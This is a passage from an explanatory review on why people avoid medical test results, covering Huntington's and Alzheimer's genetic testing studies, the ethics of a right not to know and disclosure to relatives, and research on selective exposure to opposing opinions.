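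These results don't establish that uncertainty is harder to live with than bad news. Some of these 40 people probably wanted an answer and could not get one, because the DNA markers did not always give a clear result. Someone who has never asked for the test has not had that disappointment. The study was also too small to rule out rare reactions. If one person in 50 reacted disastrously to bad news, a group of 37 would have a 47% chance of including none of them.

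To find rare reactions, Almqvist and colleagues (1999) sent questionnaires to testing centres around the world for *A Worldwide Assessment of the Frequency of Suicide, Suicide Attempts*. Of 4,527 people who had taken the test, five later killed themselves, 21 attempted suicide and 18 entered a psychiatric hospital, a total of 44 (0.97%).

All five people who killed themselves already had signs of Huntington's, as did about half of the others. The disease itself raises the risk of suicide. Alothman, Marshall and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of mortality from suicide in patients with Huntington's disease*, used English health and death records from 2001 to 2019 and found that people with Huntington's had about nine times the odds of dying by suicide compared with people without it. The five deaths may therefore have had more to do with the illness than with the test.

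The people without signs of the disease are more informative. Thirteen of them had a crisis within a year of their result, and 11 of the 13 had received bad news. If good and bad results were equally common, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. So bad results probably contributed to some of these crises, but only for roughly one in 200 of the people who received bad news.

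The true number is probably higher, because centres could report only what they had heard about. A man who moved away and attempted suicide three years later might not appear in their files. A newer study, Enroll-HD, records suicides and attempts as part of its protocol. *Incidence of completed suicide and suicide attempts in a global prospective study* (van Duijn, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) covers 20,912 of its participants. This is a better way to count, but it measures the danger of the disease rather than of the test.

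Almqvist and colleagues also found that crises were more likely among people who were unemployed or had had psychiatric problems in the five years before the test. Counsellors can use this to decide who needs more support.

According to NR Times' *Study sheds light on emotional toll of genetic testing for Huntington's* (2026), the researcher Jordan Galsworthy combined eight interview studies of people who went through testing. Before the test, participants described fear and a kind of advance grief. Afterwards, many felt more in control of their lives.

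### An experiment with Alzheimer's risk

None of these researchers could randomly assign who learned a result. Green, Roberts and colleagues did so in a trial called REVEAL, described in *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (2009). Between 2000 and 2003 they recruited healthy adults in Boston, Cleveland and New York who had a parent with Alzheimer's. The volunteers attended a 90-minute class, met a genetic counsellor and gave blood for an APOE test. The researchers then randomly assigned 111 people to learn their APOE result and 51 to receive only a risk estimate based on age, sex and family history.

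Over the following year, the two groups had almost identical anxiety and depression scores. Anxiety averaged 4.5 among those who learned their result and 4.4 among those who did not, on a scale from 0 to 63. Depression averaged 8.8 and 8.7, on a scale from 0 to 60. Green and colleagues considered five points the smallest difference that would matter to a patient, and their data ruled out a difference that large.

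These averages combine the 53 people who learned that they carried the risky ApoE4 variant with the 58 who learned that they did not. The table shows their distress about the test on a scale from 0 to 75, where a score of 20 or more may indicate a serious problem.

| Group | 6 weeks | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned they carried ApoE4 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| Learned they did not carry it | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
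| Did not learn their result | 6.7 | 8.9 | 7.7 |

Good news brought some relief, and bad news seems to have caused a little extra distress at six weeks that had gone by six months. At six weeks, the gap in distress between carriers and people who did not learn their result was 2.7 points, but with so few people the true gap could have been as large as 6.5.

Averages can hide a few people who take the news badly. Thirteen people scored high enough for the researchers to interview them about their safety, and six of them were ApoE4 carriers. Two of those six had inherited the variant from both parents, which carries the highest risk. Only three people in the group that learned its results had two copies. All 13 blamed other things, such as illness in the family or stress at work. They may have been right, but three people are far too few to show that the news is harmless for those at the highest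 risk.

People also describe the experience more negatively when researchers ask about it directly. In REVEAL, carriers were more likely than others to say learning their result had affected them badly, though they were no less likely to say they would take the test again. The review *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer’s disease biomarkers* includes a 2005 study of 76 people who had learned their APOE status. A month later, eight of the 27 carriers said they felt depressed, compared with none of the 49 non-carriers. After ten months, four carriers still did. But in later interviews with REVEAL participants, four of 17 carriers said they were relieved because they had expected their risk to be higher.

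A result can affect more than mood. *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer's Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals*, a 2022 review, describes research in which learning their APOE results made people think less of their memory and do worse on memory tests. So the St Louis volunteer who expected her results to make her worry about every forgotten name had good reason to decline them.

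Later trials compared ways of giving people their results and had no group that learned nothing, so they can't show how learning a result affects people. The second REVEAL trial tested shorter counselling, and the third compared telephone calls with meetings in person. In *CONNECT4 APOE*, a 2026 trial, 598 people aged 60 to 75 learned their APOE result by telephone or video call, and reactions did not differ significantly between the two groups.

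### Why people who took a test are a poor guide to refusers

People who expect to cope badly with a result are less likely to ask for it. Suppose that of every 100 people at risk, 20 would lose 2 points of well-being after bad news and 80 would lose 10, and that everyone knows which group they are in. If only the first 20 take the test, researchers will measure an average loss of 2 points after bad news. If everyone took it, the average would be 8.4. The measurement would be correct for the 20 who were tested, but researchers could learn almost nothing from it about the 80 who declined.

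The process of testing makes this problem worse. Counsellors help people decide whether they want to know, and some of them then drop out. Those who go ahead have had time to prepare and know whom to call if they struggle. People who declined but learned their result anyway, perhaps from a relative or a careless doctor, would have none of that support.

REVEAL's random assignment does not remove the problem, because it began only after most of the reluctant people had dropped out. Of the 301 people who had a first telephone interview, 83 left before the class, 35 after it and 12 after giving blood. The researchers also excluded people with high anxiety or depression scores, although they found that people who were more distressed before the test were also more distressed after it. According to *Associations between self-referral and health behavior responses to genetic risk information*,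 the later REVEAL trials excluded them too, along with people who had two or more close relatives with Alzheimer's.

The people in REVEAL who did not learn their result had not refused it. Some were unhappy that they had not received it, and 16% of the group withdrew from the trial, compared with 5% of the others, so some of their distress may have been frustration. The trial is good evidence that people with stable mood who want their APOE result can receive it safely, but it does not show what would happen to people who don't want it.

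People who decline might also be wrong about how a bad result would affect them. A woman who is sure that it would ruin her life may recover within months, as many of the Canadian participants seem to have done. But researchers can't check this directly without giving people information they had asked not to have.

It is more practical to follow people who decline testing and remain untested. CancerNetwork reports that Dr. Lerman compared carriers of a cancer gene, non-carriers and 90 people who had declined the test. Depression did not change significantly in any group over six months. The only significant difference was between the decliners and the non-carriers, whose scores had fallen a little.

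A study of 327 members of families with a BRCA1 variant found a larger effect among people who were already very stressed about cancer. In that group, the share of decliners with depression rose from 26% before testing to 47% a month later, whereas carriers did not get worse. Refusing the result may not have caused the increase, since the offer had forced decliners to think about cancer and their relatives were getting answers.

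Huntington's researchers can make a fairer comparison if they know which of the people who never learned their own status carry the expansion. *Characterization of a Large Group of Individuals with Huntington Disease* gives figures for such relatives in the COHORT study, using a 0-to-44 scale of how often people have problems with mood and behaviour.

| Relatives | Took the test | Did not take it |
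|---|---|---|
| Carry the expansion | 6.9 (248 people) | 6.4 (112 people) |
| Do not carry it | 4.9 (41 people) | 4.5 (224 people) |

Carriers' problem scores were about two points higher than non-carriers', whether or not they had taken the test. This gap is more likely due to early effects of the disease than to knowing a bad result. For someone with a 50% risk, these figures imply an average score of 5.9 with the test and about 5.5 without it. The margin of error on that difference is about one point either way, so there is no sign that testing made people much better or worse off.

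This comparison has its own selection problem. Only 41 of the 289 relatives who had taken the test, or 14%, did not carry the expansion, when the expected share is about half. Most people who learn that they are free of Huntington's apparently see no reason to join a study of it. The study is therefore probably missing the happiest people who took the test, which would make testing look worse than it is.

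### Living at risk without a test

Interviews suggest that some people who refuse the test for Huntington's disease have to work hard to believe that they are healthy. The model of optimal expectations assumes that they can simply believe it, which would leave them little to be distressed about. For *Maintaining psychological well‐being when living at risk of Huntington's disease*, Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 untested British adults aged 19 to 66, all but one of them at 50% risk.

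Several of them repeatedly checked themselves for symptoms. Some tested themselves by doing puzzles or reciting names and song details, and a few did this several times a day. One woman rubbed her feet together in bed and then tried to hold them still, to see whether the movement was involuntary. Passing such a test calmed them only for a while. Several also kept a group of friends who knew nothing about Huntington's, so they could spend time away from the subject. Ten of the 12 had sought psychological support at some point.

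These people knew they were at risk and avoided only learning whether they carried the expansion. They may not be typical, since Cooper and colleagues found them through a charity and a social media group for people affected by Huntington's disease. Someone who has put the disease out of her mind would not be following either one. Cooper and colleagues also cite earlier research that found similar levels of distress in people living at risk and in people who knew they carried the expansion. On average, then, neither choice seems to spare people much distress.

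People who decline testing also get less help. Cooper and colleagues point out that specialist Huntington's services mostly see people who have symptoms or are going through testing, and that other doctors often know little about the disease. Some of the distress of living at risk might therefore come from a lack of support rather than from not knowing.

### When not knowing damages health

How much avoidance harms a person's health depends on what doctors could have done with the result. People with HIV who start antiretroviral drugs early, for example, can expect to live nearly as long as other people, and once the drugs have suppressed the virus they do not pass it on through sex. A man with HIV who avoids the test goes without this protection, and so do his partners. He may still find out when he falls seriously ill, but by then his immune system is badly damaged and treatment is less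 likely to restore his health.

Learning a test result helps others only if the person acts on it. Thornton's experiment in Malawi avoided much of the selection problem by using a lottery to decide who had an incentive to collect their results. Sexually active people with HIV who learned their status were about three times as likely to buy condoms as those who did not, but on average they bought only about two more. Treatment was not yet widely available in the area, so the experiment could not measure the much larger benefit of starting drugs early.

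Avoiding cancer tests can be dangerous. Doctors can often remove a bowel tumour completely if they find it early, but may only be able to slow it once it has spread. A woman who notices blood and waits a year to see a doctor may lose the chance of complete removal. The harm from avoidance varies by cancer. Many prostate cancers grow so slowly that they would never harm the man who has them, and treatment can leave him incontinent or impotent. A man who skips prostate screening risks missing a dangerous cancer, but he also avoids a chance of unnecessary treatment.

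No approved treatment slows Huntington's disease, so finding out early does not lengthen anyone's life, although approval of the gene therapy AMT-130 might begin to change that. People who decline the predictive test can still have a diagnostic test and treatment for symptoms later. The main danger is that someone who has put the subject out of mind may keep driving or managing the family's money for longer than is safe, because people with Huntington's often fail to notice their own symptoms.

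### Plans, children and trials

Refusing a Huntington's test does more practical than medical harm. Untested people in the PHAROS study whose risk was above 90% made few of the changes to work, money and family life that known carriers made. In Oster and colleagues' model, refusing is still a reasonable choice because hope makes up for the worse plans. But the model counts only the hope of the person who refuses. A spouse who may have to give up a job to care for that person also lives with the effects of the worse plans, and may not share the comfort.

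A result can also prompt people to prepare for less certain risks. According to the 2022 review of APOE disclosure, Americans who learned they carried ApoE4 were more likely than non-carriers to plan to buy long-term care insurance. People can buy this insurance without a test, but those who avoid thinking about the disease may never do so.

People who refuse the test can still have children without the expansion. An at-risk parent passes each child one copy of the huntingtin gene, which came from either the affected grandparent or the healthy one. In exclusion testing, a clinic creates embryos by IVF and uses only those with the healthy grandparent's copy, so the parent never learns his own status. But if he does not carry the expansion, the couple will have gone through IVF and discarded healthy embryos unnecessarily, which a predictive test would have prevented.

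People who refuse testing also give up places in drug trials for carriers without symptoms. It is hard to say how much an individual loses, since an experimental drug may not work and some participants receive a placebo. The loss to research is clearer. Most people at risk don't take the test, so trials in healthy carriers have far fewer people to recruit from.

### The analysis that could not be done

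Before collecting their data, Offer and colleagues registered a plan for three meta-analyses. The third was meant to examine how avoidance affects outcomes such as well-being, life satisfaction and death rates, but they found too little data to complete it.

Only 20% of the reports in the review described avoidance without judging it, and most of the rest disapproved. Disapproval is reasonable for HIV, since the harm of going untreated is well known. But there is little evidence that people who declined to find out about Huntington's or Alzheimer's would have been better off knowing.

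The St Louis researchers could provide some of the missing data, because they were following their volunteers long before they offered them their Alzheimer's results. Comparing each person's mood, memory and plans before and after the offer would show whether declining had left the decliners worse off than before, though not how they would have taken the news.

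## Can avoidance be reduced, and is there a right not to know?

Short exercises can make people more willing to see a medical result. Psychologists have tested them mainly on volunteers using risk calculators, sometimes for a made-up disease, so it is unclear how well they would work on patients facing real news.

### Exercises before the choice

One exercise, self-affirmation, is based on a theory that people become defensive when something threatens their sense of being good and capable. Typically, a person picks from a list a value that matters to her, then writes a few lines about why she chose it and a time when it was important. The value usually has nothing to do with health, because the aim is to strengthen her confidence in another part of her life.

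*Reducing Information Avoidance Through Affirmation* (Howell and Shepperd, 2012) describes three studies in which volunteers filled in a risk calculator for a fictional disease, TAA deficiency, and chose whether to see the result. Those who had affirmed their values refused less often. People usually refuse more often when a bad result would oblige them to do something unwelcome or when the disease is untreatable, but affirmation removed both effects.

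Medical Xpress (2011) reports that volunteers who had not done the exercise avoided their result almost twice as often when told they had no control over the illness. So treatability mattered in these experiments only to people who had not first reflected on their values.

Howell and Shepperd tested a more direct method, with real diseases, in *Reducing Health-Information Avoidance Through Contemplation* (2013). People were more likely to ask for their risk of type 2 diabetes after answering a questionnaire about their motives. In another study, people were more likely to ask for their risk of cardiovascular disease after listing and rating reasons for seeking or avoiding it. Perhaps many refusals are quick reactions that people would reverse after a few minutes' thought. If so, the exercise should have little effect on people at risk of Huntington's disease who have been thinking about the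 test for years.

*Evidence that Mental Contrasting Reduces Health Information Avoidance* (Yang, King and colleagues, 2023) tested mental contrasting, an exercise in which people picture a bad future and then what they have now that they would lose. The study randomly assigned online workers to one of two tasks. One group wrote about their greatest fear if they ignored their risk of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and about what they could lose. The other group listed three reasons for learning their risk and three against, much as in Howell and Shepperd's study. Everyone then filled in a melanoma risk calculator and chose whether to see the result.

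Among the 354 people in the main analysis, 12.0% of the mental contrasting group refused, compared with 23.4% of the others. With groups of this size, the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 percentage points. That analysis left out 80 people whose written answers made no sense. With them included, the figures were 14.8% and 22.7%. This comparison is safer because dropping people after random assignment can make the two groups differ. At those rates, about 13 people would have to do the exercise to prevent one refusal.

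The trial doesn't show that the people who accepted made a better choice. The mental contrasting questions covered only the dangers of not knowing, while the comparison group had to think of reasons to stay ignorant. Yang and colleagues had no group that did neither task, so thinking of those reasons may have raised refusals in the comparison group. Mental contrasting also didn't make people more likely to ask for further information about melanoma. Because the researchers never showed anyone a risk score, they could not find out whether people would have acted on one.

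### Wording, defaults and direct contact

Wording can put people off. In Hua's experiment, far more people refused when the instructions stressed what they would have to do after a bad result. It is less clear whether better wording would persuade people who are already reluctant.

Defaults may matter too. Hua and Yang both preselected the option to see the result, but neither compared this with a different default, and no trial seems to have done so. Small payments greatly increased the number of people who collected HIV results in Malawi, but they probably persuaded people who were indifferent rather than afraid.

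Clinics have also tried contacting patients' relatives directly instead of relying on patients to tell them. *Cascade counselling and testing. Recommendations of the European Society of Human Genetics* (de Wert, van El and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results. In one study of families with harmful BRCA variants, direct contact nearly doubled the number of relatives who took the test. But a more active approach to BRCA families elsewhere did not increase testing. In a randomised trial, letting patients with inherited heart conditions choose who would inform their relatives did not increase it either. Direct contact can help relatives who have never heard about the risk, but it gives no new reason to get tested to those who have heard and don't want to know their own status.

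Getting more people to accept medical information is a sensible goal for melanoma, which doctors can treat better if they find it early, but it is harder to justify for Huntington's disease, which has no cure. According to Medical Xpress, Howell and Shepperd accept that it can be rational not to know about an incurable disease, though Howell thinks screening may be wise when people need time to prepare.

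### Tests that reveal less

A clinic could change the test instead of trying to change the patient's mind. If people refuse a test because a bad result would destroy all hope, they might accept one that leaves some hope even when the result is bad. Chen notes that Schweizer and Szech worked on the design of tests for anxious patients in 2018.

In the earlier example, a woman at 50% risk of Huntington's has comfort equal to the square root of how well she expects her life to go. She values a healthy life at 1 and a life with the disease at 0.25. Suppose that planning for the disease would raise the value of a life with it to 0.33 but lower the value of a healthy life to 0.91.

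Now suppose the laboratory offers a coarse test that tells a random half of the people without the expansion that they are clear, and tells everyone else, including all the carriers, that they "may" carry it. Of 100 people like her, 25 would hear that they are clear and 75 that they may be carriers. Fifty of those 75 are carriers, so their risk is 67%, which is high enough to make planning worthwhile.

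| Choice | Carriers who plan (of 50) | Non-carriers who plan needlessly (of 50) | Her average comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 0.791 |
| Full test | 50 | 0 | 0.787 |
| Coarse test | 50 | 25 | 0.793 |

She refuses the full test but accepts the coarse one. The differences in comfort are tiny, but as a result all carriers now plan for the disease. After hearing that she may be a carrier, she still would not want the full answer, because finding out for certain would lower her comfort from 0.723 to 0.716 on average.

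This arrangement harms the 25 healthy people who believe they have a 67% risk when the laboratory could have told them they were safe. The woman in the example agreed to this in advance, but a real patient might find it intolerable to know that her answer was in a file. Clinics can offer a less troubling version by leaving out detail, such as telling a carrier that she will develop Huntington's but not how many repeats she has. This would suit the Dutch carriers who did not want a date.

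In his main model, Chen leaves the test fully accurate and changes what the doctor says about the patient's outlook without treatment. He argues that test results are standardised and easy to verify, while doctors have more discretion over how they discuss a prognosis. His doctor wants the patient to be healthy and can't force him to do anything. The best approach depends on how the patient would react to the worst possible outlook:

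- If it would frighten him into taking the test, the doctor should warn him beforehand.
- If it would frighten him away, she should promise reassurance after a bad result. Some patients with a poor outlook will then hear the same comforting words as patients with a good one.
- If he could also refuse the consultation itself, and is neither very hopeful nor very pessimistic, she should promise reassurance before he decides about the test.

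A doctor would find it hard to keep a promise of later reassurance, because once the patient has taken the test, frightening him is the better way to get him to accept treatment. She would have to be bound by something like a fixed clinic procedure. Patients in the model know the procedure and allow for it when they hear comforting words, but real patients might take the words literally and turn down a treatment they need. Chen derived his results mathematically and did not test them on patients.

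### The case for a right not to know

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), often called the Oviedo Convention, binds the states that accept it. Article 10 gives everyone the right to know any information collected about their health, but "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed". In exceptional cases, the law may restrict either right in the patient's interests. Article 26 also allows restrictions necessary to protect public health or the rights of other people.

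De Wert and colleagues divide the right not to know into a right not to be told, unasked, that a disease runs in the family, a right to decide whether to take a test, and a right to change one's mind about hearing an existing result. The right to refuse a test is the least controversial, because doctors need a patient's consent for any intervention. The other two are more demanding because they require people who have the information to keep quiet.

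Davies (2020) writes that people disagree about the limits of the right to know, but about whether the right not to know exists at all. He discusses an example from the philosopher Roberto Andorno, in which a man called Peter takes part in a study and declines to learn whether he has mutations that may cause Alzheimer's. Peter's position is much like that of the St Louis volunteers.

In *The right not to know* (2004), Andorno defends the right on grounds of autonomy, a person's ability to run her own life. An argument of this kind has four steps:

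1. Some medical knowledge can do serious psychological harm, so a person can have a legitimate interest in not having it.
2. The size of the harm, and of any benefit, depends on her character and plans, so the choice should be hers.
3. She can't forget a result once she has heard it, so her choice is worth little unless other people respect it before they speak.
4. Respecting it usually costs other people little. If it would expose them to serious harm, her wish may have to give way.

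Most people who chose to take a Huntington's test coped with the result, but this is weak evidence of how people who refused it would have coped.

The third step has a practical difficulty. Asking a woman whether she wants to know that Huntington's runs in her family partly reveals that it does, so relatives and doctors often have to guess. Godino, Battistuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning about the genetic risk in my family*, asked 315 Italian nurses to imagine a 25% risk of having inherited a variant for breast and ovarian cancer, early-onset Alzheimer's or cystic fibrosis. Only 16 would want to hear about none of them, and 227 would want to hear about all three. This suggests that telling people about a family risk is the better choice when their wishes are unknown. But these nurses had no hereditary disease in their families, and people whose families have one might answer differently.

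### Does ignorance undermine autonomy?

John Harris and Kirsty Keywood argued in 2001 that a right to ignorance is incompatible with autonomy. People run their own lives by making choices, and they choose badly without the relevant facts. A man who doesn't know he carries the Huntington's mutation may plan for a retirement he won't live to enjoy. On this view, his ignorance weakens his autonomy, so he can't appeal to autonomy to defend it.

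Dryla (2012), in *Prawo do niewiedzy a autonomia*, replies that autonomy in Harris and Keywood's sense can't be the supreme value in medical ethics. If autonomy means being well informed, other things must be worth protecting too, such as peace of mind. The right not to know could also rest on privacy. According to the Council of Europe's *The Oviedo Convention and human rights principles regarding health*, Article 10 reaffirms the right to respect for private life. Telling Peter his result against his wishes would then intrude on his privacy, even if it helped him plan.

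Ignorance is also often less permanent than Harris and Keywood's objection implies. A man at risk of Huntington's who refuses the test today can take it next year, but he can't unlearn the result once he has it. So refusing keeps more of his options open while the test remains available, though he may make decisions in the meantime that he would regret. A woman with an undetected bowel tumour doesn't have this advantage, because the tumour can spread while she waits. The objection is therefore much stronger for diseases that doctors can treat early.

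Dive (2021), in *From a Right to a Preference*, argues that doctors should treat a patient's wish not to know as a preference to be weighed against other considerations, rather than as a right. For Huntington's, this may make little difference, since there is often little to weigh against the preference. The distinction matters more for BRCA1, where a doctor who sees a refusal as a preference might feel free to mention the result if knowing it could save the patient's life.

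### Results that nobody asked for

American doctors and ethicists have argued about the right not to know mainly because of genome sequencing, which can reveal a risk unrelated to the illness that brought the patient in. In 2013, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommended that laboratories sequencing a patient's genes for any medical reason also look for dangerous variants in 56 listed genes. They were to report what they found whether or not the patient wanted to know. Critics objected that this overrode the right not to know, and in 2014 the college changed its advice to let patients decline the extra search before sequencing. It has since lengthened the list and kept that choice.

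The college chose genes for which early action can help, so Huntington's is not on the list. Patients may still not understand what they are accepting or declining. *Massively Parallel Sequencing for Rare Genetic Disorders* explains that counsellors developed careful procedures to prepare people for a result from one gene, and that preparing someone for results from many genes at once is much harder.

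### When one result answers for two people

Respecting a wish not to know is hardest when relatives may carry the same mutation. Suppose a man's father had Huntington's, and the man has decided not to take the test. His risk is 50%, so his adult daughter's is 25%. If she takes the test and carries the expansion, she almost certainly inherited it from him, and he will develop the disease too. Her result also changes the odds for her brother.

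| | Father's risk | Brother's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before she takes the test | 50% | 25% |
| She carries the expansion | 100% | 50% |
| She does not carry it | 33% | 17% |

Even a normal result for the daughter changes her father's estimated risk. A carrier passes on the normal copy half the time and a non-carrier always does, so his risk of being a carrier falls from one in two to one in three.

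In the French study *Reverse pre-symptomatic testing for Huntington disease*, 155 of 1,611 requests for a predictive test (10%) came from people at 25% risk. These people were more likely than those at 50% risk to say they wanted the test because they hoped to have children (32% compared with 17%). Sixty percent of them completed the process, and 14 of those who did (15%) carried the expansion. That is fewer than the one in four expected from the family tree, probably because many of their parents had reached middle age without symptoms and so had less than a 50% risk themselves.

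Four parents reacted badly, according to their children. One died by suicide and three became depressed. The researchers put this at 22%, which implies only about 18 parents, so the true rate is very uncertain. The news may not have been the only cause, because the parents of carriers are also carriers, and some may already have been ill with a disease that raises the risk of depression and suicide. But a clinic would be unwise to dismiss one death among so few families as bad luck.

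Refusing to test the daughter would protect her father but take away her right to decide. The French researchers instead want clinics to make sure she understands what her result could do to him, and to offer him a conversation about it. She could also try to keep the result secret, though that may be difficult if she has IVF or becomes ill.

A patient's wish to know can also conflict with a relative's wish not to know. *Genetic testing in motor neurone disease* describes a patient who wants to know whether her illness is genetic, while her son objects because he does not want to find out that he is at increased risk. The guide advises that a doctor's primary obligation is to the patient. It also recommends that research teams studying healthy relatives should not know who carries the gene, so that they can't reveal it by accident. An independent "data guardian" sorts the anonymous results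 into carriers and non-carriers for them.

One laboratory protected relatives by misleading the patient. *Molecular testing for Huntington disease and the risk of disclosure* (2021) describes a 46-year-old with symptoms who had 44 repeats in both copies of the Huntington gene. Any child of this patient would inherit the disease, and the staff worried that the patient might have children who had never been asked whether they wanted to know. They reported a "technical problem" and asked for a new blood sample after a consultation. This gave counsellors time to intervene, but the patient had a right to an honest answer, and the staff could have asked the neurologist to arrange counselling before releasing the result.

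### When relatives would want to know

In an English court case, a man with Huntington's refused to let his doctors tell his daughters he had the disease. The doctors did not tell them even after learning that one daughter was pregnant, and she later sued for negligence. *In the family* explains that the ruling expects health professionals to weigh the harm of breaking a patient's confidence against the harm of not informing relatives. In the United States, by contrast, a federal privacy rule prohibits doctors from giving relatives a patient's genetic information without consent, according to *The law of genetic privacy*.

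de Wert and colleagues endorse breaking confidentiality only if attempts to get consent have failed, the harm to identifiable people would be serious, and relatives would probably use the information to avert it. The doctor should also disclose no more than necessary. These conditions are easier to meet for an inherited cancer than for Huntington's, where a warning can't prevent the relative's own illness. It can still affect whether and how she has children, though, and de Wert and colleagues accept that doctors will sometimes be right to break a confidence about Huntington's.

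Opinion in affected families may be moving towards openness. *Informing about Genetic Risk in Families with Huntington Disease* compares questionnaires completed by French at-risk people, patients and spouses, 148 from 2000 and 295 from 2019. The share who would tell relatives about the risk by age 18 was 59% in 2000 and 67% in 2019, but the difference could be due to chance. The 2019 group was also younger and better educated.

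### Should a clinic steer the choice?

Huntington's clinics practise non-directive counselling. The patient defines the problem and her goals, and the counsellor helps her work out what she wants without recommending an answer. The Paris Brain Institute describes a French service in which a person at risk meets a geneticist, a neurologist, a psychologist, a genetic counsellor and a nurse, and then decides whether and when to take the test.

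In practice, counsellors still influence the decision. Doheny, Dimond and colleagues (2026), in *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic*, observed 21 consultations with 15 people at risk of Huntington's in England and Wales. Counsellors asked patients who wanted the test whether they were sure and whether they would cope. After a full discussion, one woman received a letter suggesting that she might consider waiting because her mother had died the year before. Patients can't get the test without the clinic's support, so they have a reason to give the answers counsellors hope to hear.

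Fourteen of the 15 patients took the test, so the questions deterred at most one. But the clinic mostly questions people who want to know. Someone who never contacts the clinic doesn't have to explain why, and nobody checks whether she has thought it through.

de Wert and colleagues want counsellors to be more directive when a relative's risk is high and doctors can prevent or greatly reduce the harm, as with BRCA1. Counsellors should then stress the benefits of testing and clearly recommend that patients tell their families. For Huntington's, they advise the opposite. Clinics should offer counselling rather than treat testing as the normal next step, and patients should lead the discussion.

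The case for steering is stronger still for infections. A man with HIV who avoids testing may infect his partner, who has not agreed to that risk, while treatment would protect them both. Huntington's is not contagious. A woman who refuses the test may pass the disease to her future children, but she can prevent that through exclusion testing without learning her own status, where the procedure is legal and she can afford it. Article 26 of the Oviedo Convention leaves room for this difference by allowing, but not requiring, laws that limit the right not to know in order to protect public health.

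A similar argument applies to children, who can't choose for themselves. de Wert and colleagues advise against testing a child for a disease that begins in adulthood until she is old enough to decide. But inherited high cholesterol can be treated with statins from the age of eight, and they think that parents who refuse a timely test for a condition like this violate the child's right to know and to receive proper care.

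## Do people refuse to hear arguments that threaten them, including arguments made by AI?

Someone who opposes same-sex marriage may not read an article in favour of it, much as someone at risk of Huntington's disease may not open a letter from the clinic. Psychologists use the term "selective exposure" for choosing information that agrees with one's views and avoiding information that doesn't. They have studied it since the 1950s, when Leon Festinger argued that people avoid information that conflicts with their beliefs because the conflict feels unpleasant.

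### Choosing the agreeable article

In a typical experiment, researchers ask people for their opinion on a subject such as abortion, offer them a list of articles, half for that opinion and half against, and count how many of each kind they choose. In an early version from 1961, mothers said whether genes or upbringing mattered more to a child's development, and most then chose to hear a speech supporting their view.

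Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants and found that, on average, people preferred material that agreed with them by 0.36 standard deviations. By the paper's formula, about 66% of people would pick an article that agreed with them over one that disagreed.

The published margins of error imply that the true preference varied widely around this average, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 between groups of participants. In roughly one group in five, people would have leaned towards the opposing material. The table shows some of the conditions that made a difference. Each figure is converted into the share of people who, given a pair of articles, would pick the one that supports their view.

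| Condition | Preference for agreement | Would pick the agreeable article |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing material is more useful for a task | −0.39 | 33% |
| Articles come from amateurs | 0.00 | 50% |
| Person is confident in the view | 0.23 | 60% |
| Person is unsure of the view | 0.45 | 69% |
| Issue does not touch the person's values | 0.24 | 61% |
| Issue touches the person's values | 0.51 | 72% |
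| All studies | 0.36 | 66% |

People preferred the opposing material when they could use it, for example to prepare for a debate. Only 11 of the 300 groups had such a use for it, but the standard economic account would predict their choice.

People who doubted their own view avoided opposing material more than people who were sure of it. Someone who thinks they can answer an argument has little reason to dread it. In a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Aaron Lowin, people chose more opposing material when it looked easy to refute. Similarly, people with low self-efficacy avoid medical information more than others do.

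It is less clear why people did not prefer agreeable articles when the articles came from amateurs. They may avoid opposing arguments only when the arguments look strong, or they may want an expert on their side but see no point in hearing an amateur who agrees with them. In almost every study, the agreeable and opposing articles came from equally expert sources, so those studies cannot separate the two explanations.

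Having a personal stake made little difference. The preference for information that agreed with people's existing views was 0.36 for questions of personal health and development, the same as the overall average. In one analysis, people whose choices had real consequences for them were slightly more selective, but the difference disappeared once Hart and colleagues accounted for whether the issue related to their values.

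Hart and colleagues had good reason to exclude studies that offered only one side of an issue, since a person who skips an article attacking her candidate might skip all political news. But as a result, their 66% figure measures which of two articles people prefer, and doesn't show how many would refuse the opposing article if it were the only one available. A person deciding whether to take a Huntington's test can't choose a reassuring result instead, so she can only accept or refuse the information.

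### Giving up money to avoid the other side

In *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure to one another's opinions*, Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017) told 202 Americans to read eight statements opposing their view on same-sex marriage and then enter a draw for $10. Participants could instead read eight statements supporting their view and enter a draw for $7. Of the participants, 63% chose the supporting statements and the smaller prize, as did 62% when the researchers repeated the experiment with 245 people. Supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage made this choice about equally often.

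The participants gave up only a chance of $3, which was worth much less than $3. Frimer and colleagues didn't tell them the odds, but if one person in the 202 won, the larger prize was worth about 1.5 cents more to each of them. The 63% is also close to the figure of about 70% that Hart and colleagues' result for political subjects implies with no money involved. The experiment therefore shows that most people prefer views they agree with when opposing views pay almost nothing extra, but not that they would give up a meaningful sum, as some students did to avoid a herpes test.

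Frimer and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no comparison group of people who chose between two sets of statements that neither supported nor challenged their views. Some people may have picked the smaller prize because they misread the offer or didn't care about a few dollars.

Their other studies suggest that most people find the other side tiresome rather than frightening. Americans rated how interested they were in hearing why opposing voters planned to vote as they did in 2016, and in doing several unrelated activities. They rated hearing from opposing voters about the same as taking out the rubbish, and clearly above having a tooth pulled.

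In another study, 190 Americans gave their opinions on seven issues, including abortion, gun control and Donald Trump, and rated their interest in hearing from each side on a scale from −100 (very uninterested) to 100 (very interested). Average interest in hearing from opponents ranged from −29 among people who opposed Trump to +20 among people who supported him. Averaged over the two sides of all seven issues, it was about −8, which is close to neutral. Individuals varied a lot, so this average can include people who would go out of their way to avoid the conversation.

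In a follow-up with 177 participants, people were also more interested in hearing from those who shared their choice of Coke or Pepsi, or of an aisle or window seat. Disagreement about these choices poses no threat, so part of the preference for agreement must come from something else, such as enjoying the company of people with similar tastes.

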